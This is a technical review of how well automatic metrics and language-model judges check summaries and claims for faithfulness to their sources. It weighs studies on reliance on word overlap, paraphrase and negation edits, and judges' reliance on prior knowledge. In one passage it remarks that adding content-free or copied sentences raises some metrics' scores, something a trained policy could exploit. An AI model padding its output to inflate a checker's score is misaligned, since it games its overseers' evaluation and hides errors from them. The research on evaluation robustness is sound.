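Much of the later work uses ratings from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Three experts rated 16 summarizers' summaries of the same 100 CNN/DM articles from 1 to 5 on qualities including consistency with the article. Density ranked the summarizers in much the same order as the consistency ratings did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.65. (Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half.) Fabbri and colleagues suggest that measures of copied phrases did so well because most of the summarizers were not very abstractive.

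Durmus and colleagues used these ratings in their 2022 paper on spurious correlations. They consider a metric to be relying on density as a shortcut if it still correlates with density, but no longer with human judgments, in data where density doesn't predict faithfulness.

They tested two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, on the summaries. FactCC is the classifier that Kryściński and colleagues trained on altered news sentences. DAE checks whether the source entails each grammatical link between words in the summary, such as between a verb and its subject. They also tested two metrics on chatbot replies meant to follow a piece of evidence from Wikipedia.

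| Metric | Text checked | Correlation with people | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Summaries | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | Summaries | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| USL-H | Chatbot replies | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| MNLI+Adv | Chatbot replies | 0.37 | 0.51 |

On the summaries, density correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC. On the chatbot replies, density and coverage both did better than the two trained metrics.

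A higher correlation with density than with human ratings doesn't by itself show that a metric is flawed, because density is calculated exactly, while noise in the ratings lowers almost anything's correlation with them. A better test is to compare the metric's correlation with density to that of a perfect metric. A metric that reproduced the human ratings exactly would correlate with density at about 0.38, roughly the correlation between density and the ratings themselves. The usual correction for noisy ratings divides this by the square root of the raters' agreement, which was 0.71 for the experts, and gives about 0.45. FactCC and DAE are both well above that, so their scores depend on copying more than the real link between copying and faithfulness justifies.

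FactCC and DAE do pick up something about faithfulness that density misses, but not much. After controlling for density, their correlations with human judgments are about 0.18 for FactCC and 0.15 for DAE, assuming density's own correlation is 0.38. We also can't tell from these figures whether the metrics rely on overlap or whether reworded sentences are harder to check.

Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, found another problem with validating metrics on these ratings. ROUGE-3 had the highest correlation with consistency in *SummEval*, even though it only counts the three-word sequences that a summary shares with human-written reference summaries and doesn't use the article at all. For each of 17 summarizers, they replaced every person's name in its output with another name from the same article, then ranked the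 summarizers again by ROUGE-3. Only two fell below a summarizer that had originally scored significantly lower. When people checked the corrupted output of nine summarizers, all nine dropped in rank. A metric can therefore come first in this kind of validation and still miss most of the damage from swapped names, although ROUGE-3 isn't a trained checker.

### Ranking good summarizers

Developers often use a metric to decide which of two models is better. Durmus and colleagues therefore measured how often each metric ranked two summarizers in the same order as the human ratings did. They did this for all 16 summarizers, then for only those they classed as both abstractive (density below 30) and faithful (average rating above 4.5).

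| Metric | All pairs (% correct) | Abstractive and faithful pairs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right. Durmus and colleagues conclude that the metrics fail on the most important comparisons, because the best abstractive summarizers of the time were in the smaller group.

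Part of this drop comes from how they chose the group. By the averages in *SummEval*, eight summarizers meet both conditions, which gives 28 pairs instead of 120. Their average human ratings range only from 4.65 to 4.95. The top three are at 4.95, 4.94 and 4.93. Each summarizer has 300 ratings, so a gap of 0.01 is three points in total. A few changed ratings could reverse their order, so even a perfect metric might get those pairs wrong.

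The small number of summarizers also makes the percentages unstable. A metric that ordered eight summarizers at random would get 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The 38% for FactCC and DAE is within one standard deviation of 50%, so it isn't good evidence that they do worse than guessing. With 16 summarizers the standard deviation is about 9 points, and scores around 80% are clearly better than chance.

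The result for density is just as fragile. *SummEval* also gives each summarizer's density over the whole CNN/DM test set. Ranking the summarizers by those figures puts 16 of the 28 pairs (57%) in the right order. Durmus and colleagues report 40%, perhaps because they used only the 100 rated articles. Leaving out the one summarizer with both the highest density and the highest rating in the group lowers the result from 57% to 43%.

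Other work suggests that automatic metrics generally have trouble ranking similar systems. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) tested how often four automatic methods picked the summarizer that people preferred. They did so 44% to 78% of the time, and word overlap with a reference summary did as well as GPT-4. People's preferences aren't the same as faithfulness, but the difficulty is similar. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) likewise notes that language-model evaluators can tell good summaries from bad ones but can't identify the best of the good ones.

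The evidence is stronger for the full set of pairs than for the smaller group. Density ranked the full set of summarizers as well as FactCC and DAE did, so their success on that set isn't evidence that they compare meanings. In the smaller group, there is no evidence that either metric can rank good summarizers, but it's unclear whether overlap is the reason. To meet the criterion for a shortcut, the metrics would also have to correlate with density in that group, and Durmus and colleagues report no such correlation. A version of FactCC that they trained to ignore density got 59% of the smaller group's pairs right, which fits their explanation but is also within one standard deviation of guessing.

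Overlap can't explain every ranking error either. Dreyer and colleagues scored five CNN/DM summarizers with FactCC and compared the results with human judgments. Fast-abs-rl scored 87% and BART 76% on FactCC, but human judges gave them 82% and 91%. Fast-abs-rl copied slightly less than BART, so a metric that rewarded copying should have scored BART higher.

### When surface features give the wrong answer

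Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared individual summaries instead of summarizers, which gave them far more data. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, including the word pairs and named entities that a summary shares with its source, the fraction of its words that are new, and how much shorter it is than the source. They classed a summary as easy if the network was right and confident, hard if it was wrong and confident, and medium otherwise.

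They then tested six metrics on each group: the question-answering metric QuestEval, a version of SummaC, three trained checkers including MiniCheck and UniEval, and a judge based on GPT-4o-mini. They measured each metric by AUC, the chance that it scores a random supported summary above a random unsupported one. All six did worse on hard summaries than on easy ones. QuestEval and SummaC, the two oldest, fell sharply even on medium ones. MiniCheck, UniEval and the judge held up better.

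A metric that used only surface features as a shortcut would produce this result, because those features point to the wrong answer in the hard group and would make the metric do worse than chance there. But summaries with wrong human labels also tend to end up in the hard group, because the network is counted as wrong whenever it disagrees with a mistaken label.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries have the wrong label, and that the network, always confident, gives the true answer 80% of the time regardless of the label. Then:

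hard group = (950 × 0.2) + (50 × 0.8) = 190 + 40 = 230

easy group = (950 × 0.8) + (50 × 0.2) = 760 + 10 = 770

About 17% of the hard summaries have wrong labels, compared with 1% of the easy ones, so a perfect checker would appear 99% accurate on the easy group and 83% accurate on the hard one. Label errors alone could produce a sizeable drop, but they wouldn't explain why some metrics drop much more than others on the same summaries.

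The network was trained mostly on news summaries by older models, while the test data included dialogues, clinical notes and answers to questions. It may have been confidently wrong about some summaries just because they came from an unfamiliar domain, and the metrics could struggle with them for the same reason. The network's features also included length, so a hard summary doesn't always have misleading overlap.

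### Older and newer summarizers

If outputs drift from their sources as models improve, metrics that depend on copying should get worse with each generation. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. They combined nine sets of human labels and grouped the summaries by three generations of models: pre-Transformer models such as the pointer-generator, early Transformers such as BertSum, and fine-tuned versions of BART, T5 and Pegasus. The table gives balanced accuracy, with a separate cut-off for each dataset and generation. The last row averages eight metrics, including three that the table doesn't list, but leaves out DAE because it was trained on some of the XSum labels.

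| Metric | CNN/DM, oldest | CNN/DM, middle | CNN/DM, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, middle | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC, simple version | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC, trained version | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT, asked for yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
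| Average of eight metrics | 73.0 | 66.8 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 60.1 |

On CNN/DM, the average fell by 13 points from the oldest summarizers to the newest. Most of the labeled summaries came from the oldest summarizers, so a metric's overall score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how well it checks newer models. On XSum there was no steady trend.

The decline on CNN/DM probably has little to do with overlap, because the wording barely drifted. According to *SummEval*, the pointer-generator took over 99% of its words from the article, and BART and T5 took about 98%. Density fell from 26 for the pointer-generator to 15 for BART and 13 for T5, but two of the older summarizers were already at 10 and 13. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in the errors, from obvious ones such as repetition in the older models to subtler ones in the newer models.

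Even for the oldest summarizers, the average was 73.0% on CNN/DM but only 58.3% on XSum, where the summaries are much more abstractive. Every metric that needed a cut-off needed a lower one, on average, for XSum. Tang and colleagues link this partly to abstractiveness, since rewording lowers the scores of supported summaries as well as unsupported ones. A company that set its cut-off on copied summaries and then used it on reworded ones would reject more supported claims.

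ChatGPT's yes-or-no verdicts show this change more directly because they have no cut-off to adjust. Tang and colleagues report how many errors of each type ChatGPT caught, mostly in summaries from the two older generations. Averaged over the types, it caught about 57% on CNN/DM and 82% on XSum. Its balanced accuracy implies that it accepted nearly 90% of the supported summaries on CNN/DM but fewer than half on XSum. These estimates are rough because the error counts cover only some of the summaries, but they fit the pattern expected of a checker that relies on overlap, which would miss more errors in copied text and raise more false alarms on reworded text.

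Adjusting a metric's cut-off changes which errors it makes. One common type of summary error is mentioning a person or thing that isn't in the article. With cut-offs tuned separately for each dataset, QAFactEval caught 79% of these errors on CNN/DM but only 55% on XSum. The looser cut-off on XSum let more errors through, much as a looser cut-off would for BERT on reworded sentence pairs.

But the two datasets differ in more than overlap. About 70% of the errors in XSum summaries add information that isn't in the article, compared with about half in CNN/DM. The XSum labels are also less reliable, which lowers the measured accuracy of any metric. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that had received conflicting labels in different studies, and 98 of these conflicts were between two studies that had labeled the same set of XSum summaries. Not every metric becomes too strict on XSum either.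 In Dreyer and colleagues' data, people judged 45% of BART's XSum summaries to be factual, while FactCC scored them at 41% and DAE at 61%.

These comparisons also provide little evidence about today's models. The newest summarizers compared on CNN/DM still took about 94% to 98% of their words from the article, and the average word in a BART summary belonged to a copied run of about 15 words. In the CNN/DM highlights, which people wrote, 71% of three-word sequences don't occur in the article, compared with 7% to 23% for the summarizers that Durmus, He and Diab studied.

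Ramprasad and Wallace describe large language models as strong abstractive summarizers but give no coverage or density figures for them. Tang and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned models and that existing metrics could not reliably detect errors in GPT-3's summaries.

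## Do scores change when the wording changes and the facts do not?

Paraphrasing a supported summary noticeably lowers some metrics' scores and leaves others almost unchanged. This evidence comes from experiments that edit summaries, which can separate wording from faithfulness better than correlations can. In a correlational test, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small network to predict each metric's scores from surface features such as shared word pairs. Its predictions correlated moderately to strongly with the real scores. But even a perfect metric would be partly predictable from these features, because they correlate with faithfulness.

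An edit experiment scores two versions of one summary against the same source:

change = (score of the edited summary) − (score of the original)

If an edit changes an output's wording but not its facts, the source and the correct verdict stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the wording. If an edit corrects an error, the score should rise.

The coverage rule from the budget example does badly on this test. Rewriting "The council approved the budget by seven votes to two" as "Councillors passed the spending plan by seven votes to two" keeps the facts the same but lowers coverage from 1.00 to 0.60. Correcting the role swap so that the sentence reads "The council approved the budget after Mayor Ortiz withdrew her objection" raises coverage only from 0.91 to 1.00. The harmless rewrite changes the score more than four times as much as the correction.

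### Corrections and harmless rewrites

Ramprasad and Wallace ran this comparison on summaries that people had labeled as inconsistent with their sources and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a model from the GPT-4 family rewrite the uncorrected summaries in ways meant to preserve the facts: paraphrasing, simplifying, swapping in synonyms, using a less varied vocabulary, reordering sentences, adding negations that kept the meaning, or inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

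The metrics included AlignScore, a checker trained on related tasks such as entailment and question answering. Corrections and inserted sentences affected the average scores.

| Metric | After a factual correction | After adding an unrelated source sentence |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No change | Among the largest rises |
| SummaC, trained version | Small rise at most | Among the largest rises |
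| UniEval | Small rise | About as much as for a correction |
| AlignScore | Large rise | About as much as for a correction |
| MiniCheck | Large rise | Smaller rise than for a correction |
| Prompted judge | Large rise | Smaller rise than for a correction |

SummaC and UniEval were more sensitive to harmless edits overall than to corrections. MiniCheck and AlignScore responded well to corrections, but their scores also changed after a range of harmless edits. The prompted judge was the steadiest, and its main weakness was negation.

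These comparisons are a little biased against the metrics, because a minimal correction might change one name while a paraphrase changes most of a sentence. A metric's score can respond to both and still change more for the paraphrase. This difference in edit size doesn't explain QuestEval's result, since its scores didn't respond to corrections at all.

All the summaries in this experiment contained errors, so a harmless edit that raises the score makes those errors more likely to be missed. Adding a sentence from the source is therefore the most worrying edit, but its effect may have little to do with shared words. In the earlier SummaC example, one unsupported sentence out of three brought the average down to 0.67. A fourth sentence, copied from the source and scored at 0.99, would raise it to 0.75. The metric would have scored every sentence correctly, but the unsupported one would be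 harder to notice. Even sentences with no factual content can raise some metrics' scores, which a policy could learn to exploit in training.

Rewording sentences with negation lowered the scores, most of all for MiniCheck, UniEval and the judge. In one rewrite, an author who "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day became one who "did not realize" that it wasn't. Reliance on word overlap would not produce this weakness, because adding "not" to a sentence barely changes how many words it shares with the source.

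### Seven edits on long documents

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used GPT-4o to make a similar set of edits to human-written texts. The edits included compression but not reordering. The texts were 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights and 100 long answers based on computer science papers. Most of the original texts were presumably supported by their sources, so a drop in score after an edit suggests a false alarm.

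The six metrics included BARTScore, which measures how likely the language model BART is to generate the summary from the source. The table gives each metric's average score on the original legal summaries and how much each edit changed it.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Compression | Simplification | Negation | Added source sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
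| SummaC, simple version | 0.38 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.43 | +0.01 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.44 | −0.06 |

The seventh edit, using a less varied vocabulary, changed only BARTScore by more than 0.01.

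On legal text, AlignScore's average score fell by about a quarter after paraphrasing and a fifth after compression. The trained version of SummaC lost over a third after paraphrasing. BARTScore lost more than half after the synonym edit, which is unsurprising for a metric based on how predictable each word is. UniEval and MiniCheck scores barely changed except on negation.

Word overlap explains only part of this pattern. Simplification raised every score except BARTScore, although any rewording should have lowered the scores if shared words drove them. Simplification breaks long legal sentences into shorter ones, which each contain fewer facts and are probably easier to check. Replacing words with synonyms, the edit that most directly targets vocabulary, affected AlignScore much less than paraphrasing did. However, GPT-4o was asked to replace only some common words, so the synonym edit may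 have changed less text.

The two versions of SummaC also reacted differently to paraphrasing, even though both start from entailment scores for pairs of sentences. The simple version uses only the highest scores, while the trained version learns how to combine all of them, so paraphrasing may have changed the lower scores more than the highest ones.

MiniCheck had an advantage in this study because it could take the whole document as input. The other metrics scored each sentence against passages found by a search, and rewording a sentence can change which passages the search returns. Some of AlignScore's fall may therefore come from the search rather than the checker.

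On fiction and science, paraphrasing and synonyms never changed a metric's average by more than 0.04. Compression had its largest effect on AlignScore for fiction, where the average fell from 0.18 to 0.11. But such low starting scores leave little room to fall, and long documents lowered AlignScore's results far more than paraphrasing did. If a metric averages 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, at most 36% of its scores can be 0.5 or higher, so with a cut-off of 0.5, AlignScore would reject at least 64% of the fiction summaries before anyone reworded them.

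Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of its direction. By that measure, MiniCheck was fairly steady on legal text. On fiction, its average score was stable, but the scores of individual summaries changed enough to put it among the three least steady metrics, along with UniEval and AlignScore.

### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

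Some rewrites clearly changed the facts. Mujahid and colleagues give an example of a negated answer. In the original, data-driven neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics, usually from large datasets, and the type of model depends mainly on the physical problem. GPT-4o rewrote this to say that the solvers "do not learn" from such observations and that the type of model does not depend mainly on the physical problem. A checker should give this version a lower score.

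The researchers tested the rewrites with an entailment model, using the original summary as the premise and each rewritten sentence as the hypothesis. The model flagged contradictions in 54% to 68% of the sentences in negated summaries, compared with about 5% or fewer for every other edit. The researchers argue that a sentence can look contradictory in isolation even if the full summary keeps its meaning. That may explain some cases, but it doesn't explain the denials in their example.

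For this reason, the large falls for MiniCheck and UniEval are weak evidence of a flaw and may be mostly correct. The negated summaries also happen to test for missed errors, since many keep the original's vocabulary while reversing its claims. On legal text, MiniCheck's average score fell by 0.44 after negation and rose by 0.01 after paraphrasing. AlignScore's average fell by 0.14 after each, so it responded no more to edits that often reversed the facts than to edits that mostly kept them.

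The low contradiction rates for the other edits are only partly reassuring. The check counts contradictions but not added details, so a rewrite could introduce an unsupported fact and still pass. The check also relies on an entailment model, the kind of model whose reliability is in question. HANS showed that these models tend to label a sentence as entailed when it reuses the premise's words, as a lightly edited summary does.

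*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) tested an entailment model on generated rewordings that the model itself had classified as equivalent to the originals. The rewordings lowered the model's performance by an average of 12.92% on familiar data and 23.71% on unfamiliar data. The model was clearly inconsistent, but its error may have been in classifying a rewording as equivalent rather than in classifying the reworded pair.

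People find more changes of meaning than the contradiction rates suggest. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) told a language model to change only the style of scientific claims. Four researchers then compared a sample of the rewritten claims with the originals, and in 81.8% of their judgments the meaning was the same. Even when the model had added one decorative word, such as "noteworthy", they found a change in 10% of cases. Their standard was strict, since changing "20%" to "approximately 20%" counted as a different claim. They also disagreed a lot, and the share of claims in which each found a change ranged from 5% to 33%.

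AlignScore's drop of 0.14 after the legal texts were paraphrased is probably a real effect of wording, including any effect that wording had on the search. Changed facts could in principle explain the whole drop, because a perfect checker's average could fall by 0.18 if 18% of the paraphrases had become unsupported. This is unlikely, because MiniCheck and UniEval scores for the same paraphrases didn't fall at all. Both metrics' scores had changed sharply in response to negation, so they can detect at least obvious changes of fact.

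Compression is harder to judge, since leaving something out can change the meaning of what remains. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes trained checkers that sometimes reject acceptable compression, such as using one exhibit to represent a list. But a slightly different shortening would wrongly imply that the whole museum covers a single category. Checkers that accept both versions avoid rejecting the acceptable one but miss this error.

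GPT-4o also seems to have sometimes changed more than it was asked to. The computer science answers averaged 43 sentences, and the originals had an average MiniCheck score of 0.32. Adding one perfectly supported sentence to an answer of that length could raise its score by only about 0.015, or (1 − 0.32) / 44, but the average rose by 0.07. Unless many answers were much shorter than average, GPT-4o must have added more than one sentence or altered the rest of the text.

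### When does a changed score change the verdict?

A fall of 0.14 in an average score doesn't show how many verdicts changed. Every sentence's score might have dropped from 0.90 to 0.76, and a cut-off of 0.5 would still accept them all. Or the scores of 14 sentences in 100 might have dropped from 1 to 0, and the same cut-off would now reject those 14.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had language models summarize versions of each résumé that differed only in the applicant's name. They then scored the factual sentences in the summaries with MiniCheck. The scores varied between versions, especially for later sentences, but mostly stayed above 0.5.

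Wu and colleagues directly measured the verdicts of 11 open models that checked claims against tables and figures. Each claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with a version of that evidence altered to refute it. They used the share of ten runs in which a model answered "support" as its probability of support.

Correcting a claim's grammar or improving its flow usually had little effect on this probability. A more cautious tone raised it in all 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.06 for supported claims and by 0.02 to 0.09 for refuted ones. Language meant to impress reviewers tended to lower it for supported claims, by up to 0.065. These shifts might be partly correct, because weaker claims are easier to support than stronger ones. The cautious rewrites still had an effect after the researchers removed those with a hedge next to a number or comparison. However, people who checked a sample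 of the remaining rewrites judged that about a fifth had changed the claim's meaning.

Accuracy mostly held because the probabilities tended to be close to 0 or 1, so small shifts rarely crossed 0.5. But between 2% and 17% of individual verdicts changed, depending on the model and the edit. For example, improving the flow of the claims changed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's verdict on 10% of supported claims and 8% of refuted ones, but its F1 score only moved from 0.739 to 0.740 because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Some verdicts would probably have changed even without rewriting, since a probability estimated from ten random runs is noisy.

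A style edit can also change the facts in a claim. One claim originally said that a language model "excelled" at writing. In the more persuasive version, the model "attains peak performance", and the probability of support assigned by Qwen3-VL fell from 0.9 to 0. The evidence might well support the first version but not the second.

The evidence in this experiment was images of tables and figures, so rewording the claims did not move them away from a written passage. The results therefore bear more on sensitivity to style in general than on reliance on copied text.

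### Is a steady score a good sign?

Two other studies found that prompted language models were robust to paraphrasing. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the models had to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. After another model paraphrased the reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy over 285 records went from 61.1% to 62.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%. The margins of error rule out a fall of more than about three points for either model. Finding a faulty step is a different task from checking a claim against a source, so this is only indirect evidence about checkers.

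The other study is closer to an overseer's task. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, paraphrased long summaries of stories and television episodes, mainly by changing their style and the order in which events are told. People checked 200 paraphrases and judged 98% to 100% of them faithful, depending on the group. GPT-4o-mini gave the originals and the paraphrases similar scores. It had also written the paraphrases, so their style may have been unusually familiar to it.

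But a metric that gave every text the same score would pass any test made up only of harmless edits. Zheng and colleagues also created false summaries by rearranging true events to imply a different story, such as by presenting a cause as a consequence. GPT-4o-mini scored a true summary above a false one only 64% of the time, and the simple version of SummaC did so 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o-mini's scores may therefore have stayed steady on the paraphrases partly because they depend too little on the order of events, which was the main thing that made the false summaries false.

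## Do language-model judges err differently on copied and reworded claims?

The GPT judges of 2023 and 2024 missed more errors in claims that copied the source and raised more false alarms on claims that reworded it. The specialized checkers of the time did the same. Reliance on word overlap would produce this pattern, but the pattern could also arise because a small change in copied text is hard to spot. Newer judges seem to depend less on the source's wording, although the evidence is indirect.

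### Error rates by overlap

Godbole and Jia tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three trained checkers from the MiniCheck family, the largest being the 7-billion-parameter Bespoke-MiniCheck. They took the claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 human-labeled datasets, and divided those datasets into 14. They then grouped the datasets by task and sorted each group's claims into five bins by ROUGE-2 precision.

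All five checkers rejected more supported claims when word overlap with the source was low and accepted more unsupported claims when it was high. In summaries and long-form answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that had high overlap.

The published error rates for whole datasets show how the balance between the two errors varies by task. The table gives these rates for the two most accurate checkers, averaged over the datasets in each group.

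| Task | Datasets | GPT-4 Turbo, missed errors (%) | GPT-4 Turbo, false alarms (%) | Bespoke-MiniCheck, missed errors (%) | Bespoke-MiniCheck, false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 6 | 42 | 9 | 43 | 11 |
| Language-model responses | 3 | 26 | 13 | 20 | 17 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 1 | 26 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Long-form answers | 3 | 34 | 18 | 27 | 25 |
| Text written from structured data | 1 | 23 | 7 | 18 | 19 |

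Two of the summary datasets allow a closer comparison because both contain output from BART and Pegasus, which copy far more on CNN/DM than on XSum.

| Checker | CNN/DM, missed errors (%) | XSum, missed errors (%) | CNN/DM, false alarms (%) | XSum, false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71 | 21 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 26 | 11 | 32 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 70 | 25 | 6 | 28 |
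| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version | 59 | 37 | 10 | 27 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 66 | 26 | 15 | 40 |

Every checker missed far more errors on CNN/DM than on XSum, and raised far more false alarms on XSum. Nobody tuned a cut-off for either dataset, so the difference comes from the claims and their sources. ChatGPT's yes-or-no verdicts on older summaries showed the same pattern.

But the two datasets differ in more than overlap. A CNN/DM claim is a whole summary of about three sentences, so one wrong detail has more correct text around it. The CNN/DM rates also rest on few unsupported summaries. The published percentages imply that there were 59 and that GPT-4 Turbo missed 42 of them. Godbole and Jia pooled all six summary datasets before sorting, so CNN/DM probably supplied many of the high-overlap claims and XSum many of the low-overlap ones. Part of their trend for summaries may therefore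 be a difference between datasets.

GPT-4 Turbo's results differ from the small checkers' on the dataset of text written from structured data. The sources in this dataset are lists of fields and values, so a normal sentence can reuse few of their word pairs. The Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck rejected 51% of the supported claims, while GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 7%. Low overlap could explain MiniCheck's false alarms, but so could the unfamiliar format.

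### How much the checkers disagree

GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck have almost the same balanced accuracy, about 77%, but they often reject different claims. Godbole and Jia measured their agreement as

agreement = (claims that both reject) / (claims that at least one rejects)

Agreement was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. If two checkers each reject 100 claims and their agreement is 50%, they share about 67 rejections, and each rejects about 33 claims that the other doesn't.

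These differences can greatly change how reliable a model appears. People found an unsupported claim in 49% of one dialogue summarizer's summaries, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged one in 19% and MiniCheck's RoBERTa version in 79%. Yet the two checkers' balanced accuracies on single claims from that dataset were within half a point of each other.

Low agreement between checkers is also some evidence that they are not just counting shared words. Two checkers that did only that would rank the claims identically, so the stricter one would reject every claim the other rejected, plus others. They could disagree often only if one were much stricter. When two checkers reject similar numbers of claims but often disagree about which ones, something other than word overlap must decide many of the verdicts.

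### Small changes are hard to spot

An unsupported claim with high overlap usually copies its source except for one small change, such as a wrong name, while a heavily reworded claim can contain several invented details. Any reader would find the single change harder to notice, even a reader who ignored overlap.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Imagine a checker that ignores overlap and notices each wrong detail with a probability of 0.5. For a claim with k wrong details,

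chance of a missed error = 0.5^k

which is 50% for one wrong detail and 6% for four. Now let the same checker have a 5% chance of misreading each reworded phrase in a supported claim, and reject the claim if it misreads any of them. With k reworded phrases,

chance of a false alarm = 1 − 0.95^k

which is 5% for one phrase and 23% for five. This checker would show both of Godbole and Jia's trends without using overlap at all.

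Labeling mistakes could inflate the count of missed errors. If 20 of the 59 CNN/DM summaries labeled unsupported were really supported, a perfect checker would accept them and appear to miss 34% of the errors. Annotators would only have to wrongly flag about 5% of the supported summaries for this to happen. Even then, GPT-4 Turbo would have missed at least 22 of the 39 real errors. Godbole and Jia's analysis assumes that the labels are highly accurate, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

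Judges and people often disagree about individual sentences. In *Averaging Bias*, an annotator labeled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%.

### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test would put the same error into a copied claim and a reworded one. For the budget vote, it would use four claims:

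| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The council approved the budget by seven votes to two. | The council approved the budget by six votes to two. |
| Reworded | Councillors passed the spending plan by seven votes to two. | Councillors passed the spending plan by six votes to two. |

Both unsupported claims contain the same wrong number, so the size of the error can't explain why a checker misses one and catches the other. The reworded claims still require the checker to recognize that the spending plan is the budget, which could cause false alarms even if word overlap had no effect. Adding claims that rearrange the source sentence but keep its words would help separate the effect of new words from the difficulty of interpreting a new sentence.

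The test would need many sources, people to confirm that each rewording keeps the facts, and several kinds of error. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) lists 19 edits that make claims wrong, including wrong numbers, negations, reversed cause and effect, and near misses in which one key detail is wrong. Researchers could apply each edit to a copied and a reworded version of the same claim and compare the judges' error rates.

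The scoring should also consider the checker's reasons. A checker that penalizes new wording might reject "Councillors passed the spending plan by six votes to two" because of "spending plan" and miss the "six". *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes such scoring for a test of whether judges detect that an answer relies on a replaced legal clause. A judge gets credit only if it names the clause and gives the right reason, and its false alarms on matched correct answers count against it.

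### Judges that rely on what they already know

Facts from a language model's training that aren't in the source can influence its verdict. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia and false versions made by substituting details. For each false claim, the dataset also has a document altered to support it. If the altered document placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would be supported and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would be true but unsupported.

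GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with ordinary documents and about 3% with altered documents. These errors remained rare, but the average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed with altered documents. A narrower gap could lead to more wrong verdicts if the judge had to accept or reject each claim at a fixed cut-off.

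Relying on word overlap would not cause this mistake. The supported claim repeats the document's "Rome", while the true one introduces a word that the document may not contain, so a rule that counted shared words would tend to choose correctly. Reliance on prior knowledge is therefore a separate weakness, and it can lead a judge away from the claim with more overlap.

Prior knowledge can also cause false alarms when it conflicts with a claim that the source supports. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) used two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, to screen new claims before another model learned them. Each judged about 3,300 claims, and their errors were mostly rejections of true claims, often because the claims contradicted the judges' prior beliefs. Only half of the claims came with sources, so this wasn't purely a test of checking claims against a source.

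A judge may rely on its own answer even more when it sees the question. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to check answers without any source. It flagged 20% of correct answers when given only the answer and 54% when also given the question. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and compare the given answer with it. But the two prompts also differed in other wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

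### Why FaithBench scores are so low

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries by ten language models and had people label the errors in them. GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy was 58%, GPT-4o's was 56%, and the MiniCheck models scored between 51% and 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

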